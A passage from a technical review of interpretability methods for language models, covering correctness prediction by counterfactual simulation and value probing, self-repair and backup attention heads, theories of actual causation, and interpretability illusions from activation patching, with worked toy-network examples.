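To get from P(Y | V) to correctness, Huang and colleagues assume that a model that consistently solves a task does so through a systematic mechanism, and that an answer produced by the same mechanism on a new prompt is probably right. They need these assumptions because the derivation does not involve whether the answer is correct. The score ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, but a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance.

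The three-unit network, y = 2·h1 + max(h2, h3), shows both the idea and its weakness. The network outputs class A when y is at least 2, and h1 can serve as V. Suppose max(h2, h3) is 1 on half of the familiar inputs and 0 on the other half. A test input with activations (0.6, 0.9, 0) gives y = 2.1, so the class is A. Copying its h1 into the familiar runs gives 2.2 in half of them and 1.2 in the other half. Only the first half yield class A, so the score is 0.5, which reflects that the answer depended partly on the background.

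A test input with activations (1, 1, 1) scores 1, because y is at least 2 in every run. If its true label is B, the answer is wrong but still gets the highest possible score. Counterfactual simulation can detect answers that V does not reliably produce, but not wrong answers that V produces as reliably as correct ones.

### Which answer to expect

In the indirect-object task, V is the position, first or second, of the name that is not repeated. Suppose a test prompt introduces Mary and John and then repeats "Mary", so the right answer is the second name, "John". A familiar prompt introduces Anna and Tom and repeats "Tom", so the model normally answers "Anna". Replacing V with "second" in the familiar prompt should change the answer to "Tom".

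Suppose the model wrongly answers "Mary" to the test prompt. Huang and colleagues let the researcher infer the expected position from either the model's answer or the prompt. A researcher who uses the answer will expect "first". If V actually holds "second", the results of the swapped runs won't match this expectation, which reveals the error, but if V holds "first", they will match and the researcher will miss the error.

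Inferring the position from the prompt has the opposite result. It detects the error when V is wrong but misses it when V is right and the answer is still wrong. It also requires finding the repeated name, which amounts to solving the task.

Some tasks have more than one variable. To decide whether a price lies between two limits, a model has to compare it with each limit. Huang and colleagues check each comparison separately and treat the other as background. They observe that the model may skip the second comparison when the first one fails.

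### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation needs k extra runs for every answer. Value probing, the second method that Huang and colleagues propose, needs none. It trains a linear classifier to read the value of V from the directions that DAS found, using familiar prompts. The score for a test prompt is the probability of the classifier's most likely value:

score = max over values v of p(V = v)

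If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98 and "second" 0.02, the score is 0.98. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model has not clearly computed the position.

Huang and colleagues expect low scores both when V lies between two values and when it lies outside the range seen in training. The second expectation is doubtful for a linear classifier, whose confidence usually grows with distance from the boundary. If the classifier chooses between two values, a point at 2 on its scale gets a probability of 0.88 and a point at 6 gets 0.998, even if no familiar prompt produced a point beyond 3.

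### Tests on familiar and shifted prompts

The main experiments tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks. For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect the right answer but made the model less accurate.

| Task | Variable | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | position of the name that is not repeated | Chinese names | story followed by a question |
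| Prices | above the lower limit, below the upper limit | another currency sign | typing errors |
| Cities | country | another language | examples all from one country |
| Exam questions | position of the chosen option | options called Alfa, Bravo and so on | extra option claiming that A is correct |
| Harry Potter | whether to refuse | longer passages | reworded question |

In the last task, the model is instructed to pretend that it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books. It is then given a passage from one of them and asked to name the book. Because of the instruction, a response is correct if it does not name the book.

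Huang and colleagues used two kinds of baseline. One was confidence, the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The other was a correctness probe, a linear classifier trained on internal activations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt, on background activations and on the located variable.

They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Half of the test answers were correct and half were wrong. These are the results on familiar prompts, where counterfactual simulation compared whole answers:

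| Task | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, located variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Prices | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Cities | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| Exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |

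Counterfactual simulation averages 0.904 on familiar prompts, nearly the same as the probe on the located variable (0.902) and slightly better than the probe on the last token (0.883). If all prompts were like these, there would be little reason to look for a mechanism first.

The differences are larger on changed prompts. The next table covers seven of the ten changes.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, located variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
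|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices, currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities, language | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
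| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation had the best result on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. One exception was the longer Harry Potter passages, where a version of the confidence score that uses only the tokens containing the answer reached 0.931.

Confidence became a worse predictor of correctness as the model became less accurate. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence measure scored 0.933, about the same as counterfactual simulation at 0.932. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the best confidence measure scored only 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

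### Whether causal features predict better

Huang and colleagues conclude that features the model uses to solve a task predict correctness more robustly than features that only correlate with it. Comparing counterfactual simulation with confidence does not test this directly, because the two methods differ in much more than the features they use. Comparing the same kind of probe at different places in the model is a better test.

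Averaged over all ten changes, the correctness probe scored 0.68 on background activations, 0.71 on the last token and 0.78 on the located variable. Including the exam and Harry Potter tasks narrows the gap between the last two, because in those tasks the located variable is at the last token and both probes read from the same place. On the six changes to the other three tasks, the averages are 0.70 for the last token and 0.81 for the located variable. This comparison therefore gives the claim good support on those three tasks and almost none on the other two.

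The probe on the located variable lost its advantage when the names prompt became a story with a question, scoring 0.665 to the background probe's 0.749.

Some of the success of counterfactual simulation also comes from comparing whole answers, which requires task-specific rules for extracting an answer, such as "yes" or "no", from free text. On prices with a new currency sign, comparing whole answers scored 0.856, while comparing first tokens scored 0.624, no better than confidence. On familiar city prompts in Llama-2-13B, the scores were 0.877 and 0.608.

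Other work shows that observation alone can be enough to predict a model's behaviour, without knowing the mechanism. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found that observational tools could predict how small transformers that classify strings of parentheses behave on unfamiliar inputs. *No Answer Needed* reports that a simple linear probe for correctness generalises across datasets of factual questions, though less well to reasoning and arithmetic. Both results are compatible with the finding that causal features did better on average in the five tasks.

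### A known mechanism and many runs

The method can only check a mechanism that someone has already proposed. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the only shared mechanism was choosing an option by its position. That mechanism doesn't explain how the model works out which option is right, and counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence on the familiar questions.

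The mechanism is fully known for names and prices, but a short program could check those answers directly. Testing whether a price lies between two limits, for example, takes two comparisons. These tasks are useful for validating the method, but nobody would need the method to check their answers. Anthropic raises a similar issue on its Alignment Science Blog about an evaluation of its interpretability tools. In that evaluation, anyone able to sample the model could get the true result by running the counterfactual, but the company typically uses the tools where no ground truth is available.

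Counterfactual simulation also takes more runs than measuring confidence. For an answer with N decoding steps, measuring confidence takes N forward passes, while simulating k swaps takes N·k. In the price task, Huang and colleagues used 98 tokens of each answer, so ten swaps would take 980 passes instead of 98. They left a 70-billion-parameter model out of this part of the study because of the compute required.

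The method can learn from correct examples alone, while a correctness probe also needs wrong ones. This advantage is limited because the researchers chose where to intervene partly by AUC on held-out familiar prompts, and calculating an AUC requires some wrong answers.

The balanced test sets also make the task easier than it would be in practice. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model was right 96% of the time. At that rate, a detector that caught 80% of wrong answers and falsely flagged 20% of right ones would flag 224 out of 1,000 answers, and only 32 of those would be wrong.

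### Good predictions from a misidentified mechanism

A high AUC does not prove that the researchers found the right mechanism. Their choice of location already favoured places that predict correctness, so the high AUC is not independent evidence. DAS can also find directions that produce the expected answers through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

Changing an internal state can have a real causal effect on the answer even when researchers are wrong about what that state represents. Geiger and colleagues used DAS on BERT, an older language model, and found directions that seemed to record whether one word's meaning implies another's, as "dog" implies "mammal". Swapping values along these directions gave the expected answer every time. But when the researchers split the directions further, one part identified the first word and the other identified the second, with an accuracy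 of up to 98%. The model had stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation between them. The researchers found no such split when they ran the same check on the network that compared pairs of objects, which makes the hypothesis about that network more convincing.

Perfect accuracy also does not rule out other explanations. Méloux and colleagues found many alignments that passed every test in their small XOR networks.

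Huang and colleagues found that interchange intervention accuracy and AUC tended to rise together, but the relationship disappeared as accuracy approached 1. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them successfully whether or not its final answer is right. In the city task, for example, a model could recognise the name of the city every time and still recall the wrong country. Swapping the city would change the answer, but detecting the city in the activations would not help predict whether the answer was correct.

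When two candidate locations have similar interchange accuracy, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts correctness. This is sensible for detecting errors, but when the goal is to explain a prediction, it would favour steps where the model tends to go wrong over equally necessary steps that it almost always gets right.

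## When removing a cause changes nothing: redundant units and self-repair

Most of the methods so far judge a unit by how much the output changes when its activation changes. By that test, h2 has an importance of 0 in the three-unit network, y = 2·h1 + max(h2, h3), because h3 stays on when h2 goes off. In language models, removing an attention head or a whole layer often causes later parts of the model to change their outputs in ways that compensate for the removal. Researchers call this self-repair. An ablation can therefore have little effect because another unit was already doing the same job, or because another unit changed in response.

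### A removed layer and the layers after it

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, a smaller relative of Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally, and measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first is its direct effect on a logit. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes the logits by dividing the final sum by a measure of its size and multiplying the result by a matrix. If the divisor is held at its ordinary value, each layer adds a separate amount to the logit, and that amount is its direct effect. The second is its total effect, which is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

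For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than the effect of ablating it. One would expect the opposite, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use its output. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effects of the layers after it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. With no layer removed, some later feedforward blocks lowered the logit of the top answer, which the researchers call erasure. These blocks lowered it less when the layer promoting that answer was removed.

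Because the contributions add up, apart from changes in the divisor,

total effect = change in the layer's own direct effect + changes in later layers' direct effects

Suppose a layer adds 2 to the answer's logit, and removing it makes later layers add 1.4 more. The logit then falls by only 0.6, so the layer appears less than a third as important when measured by ablation as when measured by its direct effect. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

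The paper also reports that the direct effect of layer 23 explains 92% of the variance in the later layers' response to its removal. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much it restored. The compensation for layer 23 was the most predictable in the study, and nearly all of it came from feedforward blocks erasing less, with hardly any from other attention layers taking over. Takeover by attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when the removed layer was earlier in the network.

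Nobody has established why networks repair themselves. The researchers who first described backup heads in GPT-2 Small suspected dropout, which favors networks with spare units. But the Chinchilla model also repairs itself and was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues guess that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

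### Backup heads in the indirect-object task

The best-documented example of self-repair involves the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main copying heads together in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

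The rise alone does not prove that the backup heads kept the model's performance up, so Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 logits by which the backup heads' contribution had risen. Other units presumably adjusted when the backup heads could not.

These results seem to conflict with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that removing the main heads barely changed the effects of three of the four backup heads they checked, but the two studies used different measures. Gong and colleagues added up what eight heads write directly to the logits, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched single heads and recorded the total effect, which includes any response from later units. A head can write more to the output and still have a small total effect if later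 units offset it.

Gong and colleagues also developed a way to find backup heads without knowing them in advance. Given a set S of main heads, they measure each remaining head twice:

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact

In the three-unit network at (1, 1, 1), removing h3 does not change y when h2 is on but changes it by 1 when h2 is off, so h3 has a growth of 1. Removing a unit with no connection to the output does not change y in either state, so its growth is 0. Any score computed only from the intact network can give the same value to a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit.

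In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth lowered the figure to about 40%, so the backup heads respond to the loss of the original three rather than to damage in general. Results on other kinds of heads were weaker. Growth and measured repair had a positive rank correlation in 11 of 12 tests, but it averaged only 0.12.

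To use the method, a researcher must supply S. This is possible when the main heads have a visible effect of their own, but in the three-unit network neither h2 nor h3 does, so the researcher would have no reason to start with either.

### Repair by rescaling and by single neurons

Factual prompts and name-copying are narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour on ordinary text. They replaced the output of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated passages and defined

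self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, in which case removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit.

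Some of the repair involved no other head or neuron. The final division by the size of the residual stream is enough to cause it. A head that supports the right answer often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges every remaining contribution. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

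change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication, and they capped each token's figure between 0% and 100%, which discards the cases where rescaling made the loss worse. The type of ablation also matters. Zeroing one head in a small Pythia model always shrank the divisor on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while resampling it shrank the divisor on 91% of those tokens.

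Rescaling does not explain most of the growth of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth and became easier to distinguish from the other heads.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons that erase part of a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In one Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron with the largest repair effect offset at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. This neuron often differed between prompts. In a Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten with the largest repair effects on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair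 is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Redundancy, backup and standing opposition

Three small networks show how a removed unit can seem unimportant for different reasons. In each, unit p is 1 in the ordinary run.

| Case | Rule | Ordinary y | y with p set to 0 | y with p set to 0 and q held at its ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | y = max(p, q), with q always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
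| Backup | y = max(p, q), with q = 1 − p | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure | y = p + q, with q = −0.7·p | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |

Holding q at its ordinary value exposes compensation, because q can no longer change when p is removed. If q is merely redundant, it wouldn't have changed anyway, so the redundancy shows only when both units are removed.

Real backup heads can fit more than one row. The eight in GPT-2 Small already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the main heads, so they were partly redundant, and they contributed more afterwards. Rushing and Nanda also found that these heads copy names in other kinds of text, which suggests that they do not serve only as backups. One explanation they offer is that each layer corrects the remaining errors in a provisional answer held in the residual stream. A head would then add the name if it was missing, whether or not an earlier head normally added it.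 Rushing and Nanda also note that some basic kinds of head do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against this explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is always present and that ablation only makes it visible. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually shifted the values of these core neurons from those on a true statement towards those on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of various later units at each step.

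They express any replacement value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 is the ordinary value, 0 is the neutral midpoint, and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. If a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. A researcher who zeroes the neuron to remove its information therefore pushes it well past the value that signals "false".

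Within the range from −1 to 1, a later unit's contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution at the neutral midpoint, and γ measures how strongly that contribution depends on the core. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the unit opposes the verdict by 1 in the ordinary run and supports it by 1 when the dose is 0. An ablation that compares only these two states would make the unit appear to compensate for the change. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative γ counterweights. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses left out of the fit, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the pattern, and all seven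 were counterweights.

An ablation doesn't change any weights, so every later unit computes the same function before and after it. In that sense, all compensation is standing. The function could still have a threshold beyond which a backup suddenly turns on, but the straight lines are evidence against one within the range of normal activations. They are not enough to establish a single explanation for self-repair. The main study used one task, and its later units were chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit the pattern, and the response levelled off at doses beyond −1, which zeroing can easily produce.

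Parts of a network often oppose each other even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, the two contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. Doubling a layer's contribution strengthened the next layer's correction, and reducing it weakened the correction roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network.

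This looks like the standing opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that the removal creates unusual states and that the compensation may have a separate cause. GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern, yet it has backup heads, so self-repair can occur without systematic correction between adjacent layers.

### Missed causes and broken chains

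*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these findings to an old problem in philosophy. Most causal work on networks assumes a counterfactual theory of causation, on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so by this theory neither throw was a cause.

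Neurons can be redundant without being exact copies. If two neurons each add 2 to the input of a third, which applies the squashing function tanh, the third neuron's activation is tanh(4) = 0.999. Removing either one leaves tanh(2) = 0.964, a drop of less than 4%, while removing both leaves 0. A search that tests one neuron at a time and ignores small effects would miss both.

Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, where one cause keeps another from acting. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's can't, but it would have if she had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Preemption is easier to study because researchers can remove the causes they have already found and look again, as Gong and colleagues do. With overdetermination, there may be no visible first cause to remove.

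His second problem is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been safe. Complete erasure has the same structure. Suppose y = p + q and q = −p. Then q depends on p, and y depends on q, since setting q alone to 0 when p is 1 changes y from 0 to 1. But y doesn't depend on p, because y is 0 for every value of p.

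This affects how one should read circuit diagrams, where arrows link units in a chain from input to output. Mueller gives the example of a layer 3 unit in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that promotes the next item in a list. An earlier circuit, built from units that affect the model's answer, contained this unit but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller searched instead for units that affect this unit's activation, he found some that respond to particular numbers in layer 0, to sequences of numbers in layer 1, and to increasing sequences in layer 2. Keeping every such link would make most diagrams unreadable, so he recommends using varied data to decide which ones to keep.

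In a chain of three units where each depends on the one before it, the last also depends on the first if every route between them passes through the middle unit and the first can produce every value the middle one takes. The whole residual stream might be such a bottleneck, but single neurons and heads rarely are, because so many routes go around them.

Mueller argues against accepting missed causes in exchange for a manageable search, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the missed causes a biased sample. He accepts that it helps that networks are continuous, since a partly redundant unit still has a measurable effect, but he points out that researchers usually discard units whose effects fall below a threshold. Scoring units only by whether removing them changes the answer can miss redundant units in a similar way. If two heads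 each add 2 logits to an answer that leads by 3, removing either leaves it ahead by 1, while removing both puts it 1 behind.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery because it only has to separate important units from unimportant ones. They argue that a few units usually matter far more than the rest, so these still rank near the top when repair is incomplete. They make an exception for borderline units and for narrow tasks where repair is complete. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where separate contributions usually add up. For now, the evidence for compensation is much better than the evidence for exact redundancy.

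He recommends varying the data, searching over groups of units, and switching inactive units on as well as active units off. The last is the same idea as patching in both directions.

### Which units caused the output of 3

Theories of actual causation try to say what caused a particular event, including cases like Suzy and Billy. The best-known definition in computer science comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use its modified version from 2015, in which a set of variables with their actual values is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

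1. The variables have those values, and the outcome occurs.
2. Changing the variables would prevent the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The three-unit network gives y = 3 at (1, 1, 1). Setting h1 to 0 gives y = 1, so h1 is a cause. Setting h2 to 0 leaves y at 3, even with h3 held at its actual value of 1, so h2 alone is not a cause. Setting both h2 and h3 to 0 gives y = 2, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair is jointly a cause.

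The original definition lets one change other variables to values they did not have, roughly on condition that the outcome still occurs while the candidate cause keeps its actual value. With h3 switched off, y is still 3 as long as h2 is on, and it falls to 2 when h2 goes off. This makes h2 a cause in its own right, and h3 too by the same argument. The degree of responsibility then grades each cause by the smallest number k of other changes needed to make it decisive:

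responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

For h1, no other change is necessary, so k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. For h2 and h3, k is 1, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

| Account | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would y differ without this unit alone? | yes | no | no |
| Original Halpern–Pearl definition | cause | cause | cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | cause | cause only jointly with h3 | cause only jointly with h2 |
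| Shapley value for y | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Responsibility and the Shapley value are both 1/2 for h2 here, but they measure different things. If we replace max(h2, h3) with min(h2, h3), removing either unit changes y, so each unit has a responsibility of 1, while its Shapley value stays at 1/2. Responsibility also doesn't depend on the size of an effect. If the weight on h1 were 20 instead of 2, h1's responsibility would still be 1.

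The answer also depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is class A instead of y = 3, only h1 is a cause under either definition, because h1 alone guarantees that class.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produced it or to the parts that would have compensated, and they suggest using Halpern's theory to decide. In the backup network, where q = 1 − p, p is the cause under the modified definition and the idle backup is not, because setting p to 0 while holding q at its actual value of 0 changes y from 1 to 0. Measuring a direct effect uses the same operation, changing one layer while holding the later ones at their ordinary outputs. The modified definition also doesn't count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival, because a hiker who ducks survives even without a boulder.

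The definition is less satisfying when q completely cancels p. With p = 1, q = −1 and y = 0, holding q at −1 and setting p to 0 changes y to −1. The definition therefore counts p as a cause of the output being 0, although changing p cannot change that output when the network runs normally. Holding later units fixed exposes effects that self-repair hides, but it can also credit a unit with a contribution that the network always cancels.

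These causes are hard to compute because the search covers both sets of causes and sets of variables to hold fixed. Strobel and colleagues speed up the search for networks whose inputs are yes-or-no features with known causal links between them. In their loan example, high expenses without a high income can cause negative cashflow, so changing expenses may change cashflow too. Their algorithm groups many choices by leaving them undecided, then calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for the group. If the bounds show that no choice could change the prediction, it discards the group. If they show that every choice changes the prediction, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group and repeats.

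The algorithm found every minimal cause in problems with up to 28 variables, in at most three minutes per case. Each variable can be part of the cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation, which gives 3^28, or about 23 trillion, combinations. The algorithm found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of cases, so a method that returns only one would often miss others. In a case study on a US food-assistance programme, ignoring the links between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the assumed causal model.

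The causes in that study are input features, and the hidden units only help compute the prediction. One could in principle apply the definition to hidden units, whose equations are all known, but GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads alone would give about 5 × 10^68 combinations. Activations are also continuous, while the algorithm requires binary variables.

The psychologists Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas take a different approach in their model of how people judge causes. The model samples alternatives to what happened, favouring those closest to it, and scores each candidate cause by its correlation with the outcome across the samples. If an independent fair coin flip sets each unit of the three-unit network, the correlations with y are about 0.92 for h1 and 0.23 for each of h2 and h3.

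The gap between the correlations widens when the simulated states stay closer to the actual state. If each unit has a 50% chance of keeping its value of 1 and is otherwise set by a coin flip, the correlations become about 0.96, 0.12 and 0.12. The model assigns some credit to redundant causes without weighting all alternatives equally, and a researcher could compute the correlations from ordinary interventions by drawing random combinations of replacement values. No published study appears to apply the model to the internal units of a neural network.

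## When the changed network gets the right answer by a route it never uses

An intervention can seem to confirm a cause that isn't there, as well as miss a real one because of redundancy or self-repair. A researcher copies part of an internal state into another run and the answer changes as predicted, but only because the copied activations switch on a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction in a layer can produce this effect, which they called an interpretability illusion.

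### Two neurons and a diagonal direction

Suppose a network separates class A from class B. A variable f is 1 on A inputs and −1 on B inputs, and the output is

y = f + 2q

where a positive y means A. The variable f reaches the output without passing through the layer under study. That layer has two neurons. Neuron d always equals f, but nothing later in the network reads it, so it is causally disconnected. Neuron q affects the output but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. The only states (d, q) that the layer ever produces are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

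Patching neuron d, neuron q, or both has no effect, because no later unit uses d, and because q is 0 in both runs.

Patching the diagonal direction between them does flip the output. Take a B input with state (−1, 0) and an A input with state (1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that component to the B state gives (0, 1), so q is now 1 and y is −1 + 2 = 1, which changes the output to A. The reverse swap gives (0, −1) and y = −1, which changes the output to B.

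The swap therefore gives the expected answer for every pair of inputs, although the layer contributes nothing to the network's ordinary answers. The two runs differ in the disconnected neuron, and the swap turns that difference into a change in the dormant neuron, which affects the output. For a direction at angle θ to the d axis, the swap changes q by 2·cos θ·sin θ, or sin 2θ. With the weight of 2 on q, any angle between 15° and 75° reverses the class. Many directions would therefore satisfy distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until swaps along it produce the expected answers.

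Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model on the indirect-object task. Patching it changed the predicted probabilities through a route outside the known circuit, while patching the whole feedforward layer containing it had no such effect. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, they also link the illusion to rank-one editing of facts. An edit can succeed through a route that the model doesn't use to recall the fact, which would help explain why causal tracing barely predicted where edits work. They accept that patching along directions can work, and present a successful case on the indirect-object task, where earlier manual work had shown where the real feature was.

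In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept.

A disconnected component doesn't by itself discredit a direction. Suppose the two neurons have the state (1, 1) on A inputs and (−1, −1) on B inputs, and only the second neuron feeds into later units. The diagonal is half disconnected, but swapping along it turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), a state the network produces on A inputs. In the earlier example, the swap produced (0, 1), a state that no input produces.

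### How far interventions leave the natural distribution

The natural distribution is the set of activations a network produces on ordinary inputs, with their usual frequencies. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions produce activations outside this distribution and when this matters.

Grant and colleagues use a geometric argument to show that mixing natural states can produce an unnatural one. If the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Activations rarely fill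 such a box, because neurons tend to vary together.

They then tested three methods in trained language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and swapping along directions found by DAS. They compared the changed states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the changed states were further from the natural states than the natural states were from each other. Other researchers have deliberately moved activations much further from their natural values, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

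A change that moves an internal state outside the natural distribution can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies a state h by the weight matrix W, and a change v satisfies W·v = 0, then W·(h + v) = W·h and nothing downstream changes. A change may also be harmless when later layers use only part of the information in a value. For example, if they use only the sign of a unit, replacing 3 with 0.5 has no effect, even if 0.5 never occurs alongside the current values of the other units.

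Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim it is meant to support. Moving along v is harmless for a claim about what the whole layer computes, but it may not be for a claim about one weight, because the individual products in W·v can be large even though they cancel out.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Their worked example has four activations a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

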